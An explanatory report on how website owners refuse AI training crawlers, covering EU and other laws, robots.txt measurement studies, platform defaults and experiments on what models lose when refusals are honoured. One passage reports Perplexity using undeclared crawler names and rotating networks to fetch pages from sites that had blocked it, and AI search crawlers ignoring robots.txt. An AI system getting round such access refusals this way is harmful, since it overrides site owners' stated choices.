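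In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt and to "identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols" (quoted in slides from the web standards body W3C, 2025). They also promise not to bypass paywalls, to exclude notorious piracy sites, to reduce the risk of infringing output and to accept complaints from rightholders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still meet the duties in Article 53, but have to show compliance in some other way.

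These promises cover only the crawling that companies do or commission. An earlier draft of the Code would also have committed them to asking about datasets collected by others, but the final version dropped this. The Code therefore doesn't restrict companies from using text in third-party archives, although the duty in Article 53 arguably applies to it.

The promise about other protocols is vague because so many exist. Open Future lists several, including a system that Cloudflare launched in September 2025 and a licensing format, RSL, that American publishers and delivery networks support. In late 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of generally accepted protocols. Without such a list, a rightholder can't be sure which signals a developer will look for.

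The AI Office, a part of the Commission, has been able to enforce Article 53 since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and ultimately have a model withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether a company has a proper policy, but under the Act it isn't expected to examine training data work by work. A newspaper that wants compensation for one article still has to sue for copyright infringement in a national court. Some developers, such as the makers of Apertus, a Swiss model built to follow the EU's rules, have gone further than the law clearly demands.

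### Personal data

Copyright lets the newspaper refuse, but it gives no say to the engineer named in the bridge article. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the engineer a say. Under the GDPR, anyone who processes information about identifiable people needs a legal basis. Developers can't realistically ask everyone on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, they must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Those people can object, and stricter rules protect sensitive information, such as details of health or political opinions.

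In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, and the court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective way to pursue it with less data. They took into account that search engines could already find the posts, and that users could object through a form or make their posts private. Meta had also said that it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The court thought the ban on using sensitive data would apply to details about other people in the posts only once the person concerned asked for their removal.

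The judges made only a provisional assessment because the proceeding was urgent. Their reasoning also applies much better to a platform than to a crawler. Meta could notify its users and give them a form for objecting, but a company that scrapes a forum usually has no relationship with the people who wrote there, many of whom will never learn that it has their posts. An objection, like a deletion on Reddit, also does little once a model has trained on the post.

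New European guidelines on scraping personal data would treat robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs as relevant to whether the collection is lawful, according to *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* by Zyte, which sells scraping services and dislikes the idea. The guidelines would give robots.txt files a second legal effect in Europe, protecting the people a page describes as well as its owner. Meanwhile, the Commission moved in the developers' favour in November 2025 by proposing to amend the GDPR to confirm that AI training can be a legitimate interest, while giving people an unconditional right to object.

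### Japan, the United Kingdom and India

Japan gives owners much less power to refuse. Since 2019 its copyright law has let anyone use a work, commercially or not, if the purpose isn't to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses, and the law gives data analysis as an example. Owners can't opt out, but the exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm their interests. Guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 suggests this could happen if a developer ignored a robots.txt file on a site that was likely to sell its content as a dataset. In August 2025 three of Japan's largest newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued Perplexity, mainly over its retrieval of their articles.

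British law has an exception only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model in the United Kingdom ordinarily needs a licence. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and very few of the more than 11,000 responses to its consultation backed the plan. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, which leaves the strict rule in place. The rule does little for British rightholders, because developers can train elsewhere. Getty dropped its main claim about training against Stability because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained its model in the United Kingdom.

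A committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a third arrangement in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body that would distribute it. The Indian technology industry's association dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out. Of these schemes, the committee's would probably change training data least, since no text would leave the corpus. The money would be hard to divide, because if a model learned the same fact from a thousand pages, nobody can say how much each page contributed.

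In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise, though he thinks an unrestricted exception would bring larger economic gains. He also warns that countries with strict rules may lose the chance to build models that understand their own culture. This seems overstated for widely used languages. Foreign developers can train on British text, for example, whatever the UK's rules are. The worry is more serious for a language with few publishers. If the main newspapers in Latvian or Slovene opted out, and developers respected the opt-outs, no similar text from abroad could replace them.

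### Who must reveal what they trained on

An owner can't enforce a refusal without knowing who copied the text. Article 53 therefore also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, say whether they licensed data or used their customers' data, and describe their crawlers and how they handled opt-outs. For scraped text, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer.

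According to Cornelißen, Szpunar points to this summary as a way for owners to check whether developers respect their refusals. That seems optimistic. A newspaper with a long online archive may well appear among the top 10% of domains, but a hobby site with a page about the bridge probably won't. Even the newspaper couldn't tell from the list which articles the developer took, or whether it took them before or after the refusal.

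Since January 2026, a similar law in California has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law doesn't give rightholders a right to refuse the use of their work for training, but the summaries could help them decide whether to sue.

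xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets and compel it to speak. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction. In May 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn that decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. xAI's trade-secret argument is plausible for an unusual choice of sources that a rival could copy. It looks weaker for the bare fact that a developer scraped a public site, which the site's owner may already be able to see in its server logs.

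## How much of the web has been closed to AI crawlers, and by whom?

Most large news sites refuse AI crawlers, but most small sites don't. Published estimates of the share of the web closed to them range from under 1% to 60%, depending on which sites researchers studied and whether they counted sites or words. When a small site does refuse, its owner often did not write the refusal.

### The 2024 audit

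*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply text to three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all drawn from Common Crawl. One sample combined the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each corpus, for a total of 3,950 after removing overlaps. The other was a random sample of 10,000 from the ten million domains that appear in all three. The team collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service, from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages.

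A token counted as restricted if it came from a domain whose robots.txt file closed the whole site to at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. In mid-2023 about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora were restricted. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and among the largest domains it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced GPTBot and Google-Extended. Most of the newly closed sites had already kept crawlers out of some pages.

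The figures measure how much text a developer could no longer collect if it obeyed the robots.txt files of April 2024. Text already in the corpora was unaffected. The figures overstate the loss for any single developer, because they fully count sites that blocked only OpenAI. Among C4's largest domains, owners had closed 25.9% of tokens to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic, 9.8% to Google's AI crawler and 4.1% to Meta. Blocking crawlers by name favours little-known developers, because site owners are less likely to list them.

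Terms of service were far more restrictive. Some 45–55% of the tokens came from sites whose terms limited crawling or AI use, although the estimates have wide margins of error (53% for RefinedWeb, plus or minus 30 points). Crawlers seldom follow these terms, so in practice the terms mostly did not keep them out.

### Measurements since 2024

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that, among popular websites in general, 9.5% disallowed CCBot, 6.5% disallowed ChatGPT-User and 6.0% disallowed Perplexity's crawler. About 4% disallowed Googlebot, Google's search crawler, so some of the sites that disallow AI crawlers probably want no crawlers at all. The share disallowing Googlebot hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, while refusals of GPTBot rose from the summer of 2023.

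The newest and largest count is in Lawenda (2026), *Who sets the consent signal?* In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in Common Crawl's recent lists. Of the 3.4 million sites that answered, 45,837 (1.3%) published some opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. A site counted as opting out if it disallowed a named AI crawler, carried a machine-readable "no training" line or tag, or stated a refusal in words in a file meant for machines.

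Terms pages added almost no opt-outs. Lawenda estimates that at most 0.092% of sites in any of the five countries opt out there, counting only refusals of data mining or AI training. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, reports a much higher 45–55%. That figure is a share of tokens, which gives large sites most of the weight, and it includes general bans on crawling. In the audit's random sample, 16% of domains had restrictive terms.

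Lawenda also showed that lists like his undercount opt-outs. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks CCBot rarely appears in its archive or in any list made from it. Slovakia publishes its full register of domains, so he checked the undercount there by drawing 10,000 domains at random. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, against 2.94% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl, which means the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. The 2024 audit drew its domains from corpora built on Common Crawl, so it may also undercount sites that had already blocked CCBot.

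### Whose decision is it?

European law treats an opt-out as the rightholder's decision, but many owners have never seen their robots.txt file, because the company that runs their online shop or hosts their site writes it for them. Lawenda compared the files with these companies' templates and with each other, and sorted the opt-outs into four groups:

- vendor defaults, which a platform writes unless the owner changes a setting
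- vendor options, which a platform writes only if the owner switches them on
- shared files, which match no known template but are identical on two or more sites, as when owners copy a list from the web
- individual files, which appear on one site only

Vendor defaults produced 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but 15–20% in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Archived copies of 25 shops' files show that the opt-out appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, apparently in a single update. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops now have it. Lawenda calculates that without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

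Few website owners use a setting against AI crawlers if they have to find it themselves. The web host Squarespace offers one, and 0.19% of its live sites in the five countries use it. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, refuses AI crawlers unless the merchant decides otherwise, and 95% of its shops refuse them. Even the individual files may not reflect a personal decision, because Lawenda's checks labelled 43% of them as generated by software.

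Some shopkeepers may have seen Shoptet's default setting and approved of it, and others would surely opt out if asked. But the Hamburg litigation has left open whether a default counts as the rightholder's own reservation. If it doesn't, most Czech opt-outs may have no legal effect. They also cover mainly online shops, so the rise in the Czech rate probably closed off many product descriptions but little journalism.

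### Cloudflare

Cloudflare can do what Shoptet does on a much larger scale. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) puts Cloudflare's share of global internet traffic at over 16%, and the company can block crawlers as well as publish refusals.

In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, which in practice meant asking the owners of new domains whether they wanted the block. A year later it planned a stronger default. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* divides automated visitors into search crawlers, agents that act for a person in real time, and training crawlers. From 15 September 2026, new domains would have blocked agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements. Anyone who blocked training would also have blocked crawlers that collect for both search and training, and *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* lists Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot among them.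 So a newspaper would have had to choose between refusing AI training and appearing in Google's results.

Cloudflare relaxed its policy in August. Lee's *Say it once* describes a new setting, Disallow, which writes a "no training" preference into the site's robots.txt file but still admits some mixed crawlers. Their operators must obey the preference, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show owners which pages they made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. Cloudflare blocks mixed crawlers that don't qualify. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour such opt-outs, while Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending in September.

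Cloudflare has also limited its disallow default to new customers who tick a box saying "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain". Other new customers start with nothing blocked, and existing customers keep what they had. Most of the 17% of Cloudflare sites that refuse training must therefore do so because of the earlier prompt or their owners' own choice. That 17% is also hard to compare with Lawenda's 1.3%, because a block inside Cloudflare's network doesn't appear in robots.txt and he couldn't see it. He says that his figures probably understate the influence of such companies. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file, which he could see, appears on at most 2.1% of the sites Cloudflare serves in any of the five countries.

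Cloudflare also introduced pay per crawl in July 2025, which lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each request instead of refusing them. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives a "payment required" error with the price, and can then retry with an offer to pay. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a second scheme, now in beta, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and Cloudflare handles billing and payment. This scheme charges for use instead of copying, which suits publishers whose articles appear in chatbot answers, but they have to rely on the AI company's own count.

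### News publishers, forums and small sites

Publishers' main complaint is that AI crawlers take pages and send back few readers. Cloudflare reported that in mid-2025, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's crawler 1,700, and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in large numbers, and the ratios compare a search engine with companies that were crawling partly to train models. Even so, a site that depends on advertising has little reason to let AI crawlers in for free.

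News sites restrict AI crawlers the most. In the 2024 audit, nearly 45% of the news tokens from the largest domains were fully restricted, up from 3% a year before. Forums and social media were the other main source of new restrictions. Academic sites made up about a tenth of the largest domains, but Longpre and colleagues do not name them among the most restrictive. Many journals keep their articles behind subscriptions, so a count of robots.txt files is a poor measure of how much scholarly writing a crawler can reach.

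In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers in the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and bias. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file. Among all working sites, about 58% of the reputable ones and 7% of the misinformation ones closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler.

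Popularity explains only part of the gap. The two groups behave much alike among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but differ among less popular ones. The labels rest on human judgement and cover mostly English-language outlets.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also sent requests to each home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, to find out which sites actually block them. ClaudeBot was blocked by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, and Anthropic-AI by 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the sites that blocked both names, about half of the reputable ones also disallowed both in robots.txt, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Most likely, the misinformation sites' hosts or security software do the blocking and their owners never wrote a policy. Misinformation sites are therefore less open to crawlers that give their names than their robots.txt files suggest.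 But a developer who relied on copies from other sources and checked only robots.txt would still end up with a corpus that leans towards the less reliable sites. This doesn't establish whether a model's values would lean the same way.

The share of reputable news sites that closed their site to at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% by May 2025. The share refusing GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, has stayed around 52% since May 2024. Publishers that had already refused OpenAI went on to refuse other companies' crawlers, and the share refusing ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42% in a year.

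Most small sites do not opt out. In Lawenda's data, sites on a list of the world's most popular were 3.6 to 13 times more likely to opt out than the rest, depending on the country, and 31% of the German sites in the global top 10,000 did so. Owners of small sites may lack the time or skill to opt out, or some may want chatbots to mention them, but the data don't show which.

| Sites measured | Date | Share that refuse | Source |
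|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | 60.0% close the site to at least one AI crawler | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | 9.1%, same measure | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| The 2,000 largest domains in each corpus | April 2024 | 26.5% have a restrictive robots.txt | Longpre and colleagues |
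| Random domains from the same corpora | April 2024 | 3.4%, same measure | Longpre and colleagues |
| Popular websites | 2025 | 9.5% disallow CCBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Listed sites in five European countries | October 2026 | 0.70–3.82% opt out of AI training | Lawenda |

### Which crawlers ignore robots.txt?

The largest companies' training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, according to earlier work that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite. There is stronger evidence that crawlers fetching pages for AI search disobey it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a robots.txt file stricter in stages and used access logs to measure how bots responded. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, AI search crawlers scored 0.90 when the file set only a 30-second wait between requests, 0.67 when it limited them to certain pages, and 0.35 when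 it closed the site. The first score may overstate their compliance, because a crawler that visits rarely will meet the 30-second limit even if it hasn't read the file. The researchers therefore compared each result with the bots' behaviour under the site's ordinary file.

Perplexity is the best-documented case. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawler names and rotating the networks its requests came from to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler (*terms.txt*, 2026). Publishers were already suspicious in July 2024, when 26 reputable news sites withdrew the partial access they had given its crawler, a month after press reports that Perplexity ignored robots.txt.

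Log studies can also attribute violations to the wrong company, since any scraper can identify itself as GPTBot. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the violations to such impostors. Scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers are harder to correct for because they look like human readers in the logs, so measured compliance is probably too high for the scrapers that matter most.

### The IETF and a common vocabulary

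Site owners who block AI crawlers by name miss some of them. In the five countries Lawenda studied, between 20% and 42% of the sites that disallow AI crawlers name only one operator's crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, but did not disallow its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025 so that sites could state their preferences by use instead of by crawler name. The group is writing a vocabulary for uses such as training and search, and a way to attach a preference to content through robots.txt or a header the server sends with each page. It hasn't finished, and the signal that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October has gone ahead without it.

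The design of an opt-out standard may matter less than who adopts it. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which was designed for the EU opt-out, is the main mechanism in at most 1.7% of the opt-outs Lawenda found. Content Signals, which Cloudflare launched in 2025, accounts for 81% of Czech opt-outs because Shoptet chose it. But Shoptet's line, "ai-train=no", isn't the wording the four companies have promised to honour, so a crawler that looks only for that wording would miss it. The EU's Code of Practice may still oblige the companies to respect Shoptet's line, because it includes a promise about other machine-readable protocols.

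### Archives and researchers

Website owners who try to block AI companies often block web archives too. In the 2024 audit, 83% of the sites that restricted any of the organisations studied also restricted Common Crawl, and 32% restricted the Internet Archive. Some had used an asterisk to ban all crawlers, which was less work than listing them. Common Crawl says that more than 10,000 research articles cite its data, and many have nothing to do with AI. Restricting the Internet Archive also takes material away from web historians and from people who measure refusals, since both the 2024 audit and the misinformation study reconstructed old robots.txt files from its copies.

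It is reasonable for site owners to block Common Crawl's archive, because AI developers can still get text from it when a site refuses GPTBot but admits CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Many owners do admit CCBot, knowingly or not. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that disallow AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also disallow CCBot.

A signal about how pages may be used could keep more of them in Common Crawl's archives, because a site owner could admit CCBot and still refuse AI training. That refusal would have to bind anyone who later downloads the archive. Developers could check the archived robots.txt files before training, but nothing forces them to.

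## What does a model lose when its developer honours the refusals?

A developer that trains on old web archives can check each site's current robots.txt file and drop the pages of every owner who now refuses AI crawlers. In the one controlled experiment on this, models trained without those pages scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge, and slightly worse in medicine and on some kinds of factual question. But those models were tiny by current standards. The best-known large model whose makers followed the same rule trails its rivals, though it differs from them in many other ways.

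### Two ways to measure the cost

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call this cost the data compliance gap. For any given test, it can be written as:

gap = score of a model trained on the full corpus − score of a model trained without the opted-out pages

The two models must differ only in their training text. The gap between them can vary by test, and it depends on the models' size and how much text they were trained on. The team calls the filtered corpus "compliant", which means only that it respects robots.txt. It may still contain pages whose owners forbid AI training in their terms of service.

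The team began with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it visits a site, so its older crawls include many pages from sites that later disallowed crawling. Using the robots.txt files from January 2025, the researchers removed every document from sites that disallowed AI crawlers on a list of about a dozen, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, or that disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk. This removed 8% of the tokens.

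They measured the gap in two ways. The first was to train one model from scratch on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, which is exact but takes a lot of computation. The second was to train a single model on filtered text, copy it, and finish training the copies on different text, with or without refused pages, while shrinking the size of each parameter update. This only approximates the gap, but it takes less computation and resembles the position of a developer who acquires refused text late in training.

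All the models had 1.5 billion parameters. For the first method, each read 100 billion tokens.

### Which pages disappeared, and which copies stayed

Most of the twenty sites that lost the most documents covered news, science and technology, or health. The team then used a classifier to sort both corpora by topic and page type. The overall mix hardly changed. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, and the share of personal blogs rose, as one would expect if publishers refuse and bloggers mostly don't.

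Some text from news sites that had refused scraping still reached the corpora through blogs. To measure how much, the researchers counted the share of documents in each corpus that had at least one 50-gram (a run of 50 consecutive words) in common with pages from three sites that had refused.

| Site matched | Full corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
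| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Removing the sites that refuse cut the share of documents that overlap with The New York Times by only about a quarter. Many of the remaining matches that the researchers read were republished Times text. One blog had reposted an article about a quantum computing laboratory, and the entertainment site Unilad had quoted a billionaire's opinion piece at length.

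The other two sites are less clear cases of leakage. Medical Xpress republishes material from elsewhere, such as a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, which also appeared on an Australian site for doctors. The Stack Exchange matches were mainly passages that its users had quoted from other sources, including lines from Poe's "The Raven". In such cases the filter removed one copy of a text that the refusing site never owned.

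A developer could catch reposts by comparing every document with the refused articles, but it would need a copy, or at least a digital fingerprint, of each article. Fan and colleagues think filtering by web address is still the most practical method.

A repost gives the model the same facts as the original, in the same sentences. The 50-gram figures probably understate how much knowledge survives, because they don't count texts that report the same facts in different words. If a local newspaper refuses scraping but a councillor's blog also says that the bridge opened in 1931, the date stays in the corpus even if the two texts share no run of 50 words.

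### General knowledge

On ten standard tests of school science, common sense and general knowledge, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the model trained on the filtered one 42.8%. The filtered model leads only because of Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5% there, against 52.2% for the full-corpus model. Without Winogrande, the full-corpus model leads by about 0.3 points. Both leads in the average are too small to mean much.

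These averages are weak evidence because the models were poor at several of the tests. Both scored 32.0% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25%, and about 20% on a five-option common-sense test, which is no better than guessing. If neither model knows the answers, we can't tell from the scores which of them had the better training text. The models did much better on some easier tests, such as one of elementary science on which they scored 70.0% and 69.1%, and the small gap there is more informative.

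A second set of questions, called Pinocchio, tests several kinds of factual knowledge. The filtered model did noticeably worse on two of them, structural knowledge (facts that a source presents in tables, lists or databases) and adversarial knowledge (tested with claims altered to mislead a model). Fan and colleagues suggest that the refused mathematics, science and medical pages contained many tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

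### Removing the news

To test what would happen if every news publisher refused, the researchers also removed the remaining pages of 1,158 publishers from the filtered corpus, which cut its tokens by about another 4%. A model trained on what was left averaged 42.6% on the ten general tests. It also did no worse on Pinocchio's questions about how facts change over time or about political claims, where newspapers seem most likely to matter.

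The team attributes this result to republished articles and other sources of the same facts, which seems right for widely reported events. But the 1,158 excluded publishers are far from all news publishers (the misinformation study covered nearly three times as many reputable news sites), so the corpus probably still included many small newspapers, which are the most likely to be the only source for a story. The tests also contain no questions about local facts, such as when a particular town's bridge opened.

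In a further test, the researchers gave each model the first 256 tokens of 12,800 New York Times articles and compared its continuations with the real ones. The longest run of matching text was 8% shorter for the model trained on the filtered corpus. That model also scored 27.5% on a thousand factual questions drawn from the articles, against 28.9% for the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

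Fan and colleagues treat this second result as a loss of specific knowledge. It may well be one, but the difference is 14 questions out of a thousand, about the expected sampling error, and both scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give. GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 89.8% of the same questions correctly without seeing the articles. The small models had learned so little from the Times in either case that removing it could hardly lower their scores.

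### Medicine

The clearest sign of a loss was in medicine. Using the second method, the researchers took the model trained on filtered text and restored refused pages from news, medical, or mathematics and science sites during the last stretch of training. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the model with the medical pages restored scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, against 61.4% for the model without them. On a set of public health and science questions, the scores were 46.9% and 44.5%.

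Chance alone moved some scores by about a point. For example, adding mathematics pages raised the public health and science score by 1.1 points. The medical gains are only slightly larger, and each comes from a single model. PubMedQA's test has 500 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is eight more correct answers.

The restored medical pages also came to about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. Medicine may therefore stand out partly because a few large health sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, had withheld so much text. A developer could probably replace some of it, because one of the refusing sites was BioMed Central, an open-access publisher whose papers are also available from public archives.

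At 100 billion tokens, restoring the medical pages had not improved accuracy on PubMedQA (57.0% against 57.4%). That could mean that a model benefits from specialised text only once it has learned enough to use it, in which case better models would lose more from refusals. But on Pinocchio as a whole, the gap shrank with longer training, and results from two training lengths are too few to settle the question.

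### Apertus

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, applied the same filter to Apertus, a family of much larger models. These have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Fan and several of her co-authors also worked on Apertus, so it is not an independent check on their method.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied refusals retroactively in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large collections drawn from Common Crawl, then fetched the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the top million English sites and the top million non-English sites. If a file blocked AI crawlers from any content, they deleted that content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024, so a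 newspaper that first refused in 2024 had its 2013 articles removed too. If a site had no reachable file, they kept its text.

Honouring owners' refusals removed an estimated 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The team's quality filters removed far more. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that those filters keep only about the best third of the raw text.

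The table compares the models' scores after pretraining with those of other models of similar size. Meta, which makes Llama, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data for its OLMo 2 models but did not apply later refusals to old crawls.

| Model | Language understanding, average | Factual knowledge, average | MMLU |
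|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model is competitive, and it beats Llama 3.1 8B on factual knowledge, partly because it does well in languages other than English. The larger one matches Llama on language understanding but scores well below it on factual knowledge. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's MMLU score by 12.5 points and Apertus's by only 3.6.

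The shortfall of more than ten points seems more likely to come from a problem in training the 70-billion-parameter model than from the refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that a tight schedule kept them from working out how to scale the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A poor choice could hold a large model back whatever text it is trained on. Refusals may hurt large models more than small ones, because large models have room to learn rarer facts and the refused pages held some of them. But it is hard to see how losing 8% of the English text could account for most of the shortfall.

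Apertus also differs from other companies' models in ways unrelated to the refusals, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Its team removed the 5% of documents that its classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages, used only permissively licensed code, and gave about 40% of the training text to languages other than English. It also skipped a small share of tokens when calculating the loss, to keep the models from memorising long passages. Meta had trained Llama models on pirated books, which a robots.txt filter would not have removed. To measure the effect of the refusals alone, someone would have to train a second Apertus without the filter, and nobody appears to have done so at 70 billion parameters.

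People who use Apertus blame its data for part of the gap. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who says that being fully open means doing without some data and that this affects performance. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that prefers Apertus for some translation work, describes a slight quality gap. Both are talking about the whole policy of using only open data, which also rules out licensed text, and not just about robots.txt. Apertus is weakest in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Its makers point out that most of its rivals had extra post-training that improves these skills, which the first Apertus did not have.

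### A filter with a date on it

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, continues the training of the first version, with 2 trillion more tokens for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The new text runs to April 2026. But the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the disclosure that the EU's AI Act requires, states that the team used the same January 2025 list of robots.txt files as before.

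A newspaper that disallowed GPTBot in the spring of 2025 but still allowed CCBot could therefore have its articles in Apertus 1.5. If a developer that has built its reputation on honouring refusals uses an eighteen-month-old list, others will probably not do better unless the law requires them to update their lists.

Fan and colleagues' results also describe conditions in January 2025. The researchers simulated further refusals only for news, not the withdrawal of all health sites or all forums, where the text may be harder to replace. They also counted only refusals made through robots.txt. A developer that also honoured terms of service, which restrict about half of the text in the corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited, would lose many times more than 8%.

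### Bigger models and smaller languages

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise text more readily. A model with 1.5 billion parameters won't learn when the bridge opened from one newspaper article, so removing the article makes no difference. A model a thousand times larger might learn the date from a handful of pages, so losing the newspaper could matter. The experiment was therefore least able to detect a loss of rare facts, which is the loss one would most expect. The team also says that its models were too small to test reasoning in mathematics and science.

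The design has another limit that matters for the largest developers. Both models trained from scratch used 100 billion tokens, a small part of the available text, so other pages replaced the refused ones in the filtered model's training data. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a different mix of text, not of a shortage. A company that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would have to train on 8% less, repeat pages, or look for substitutes. No larger replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The tests also measure knowledge, so two models with the same scores might still behave quite differently.

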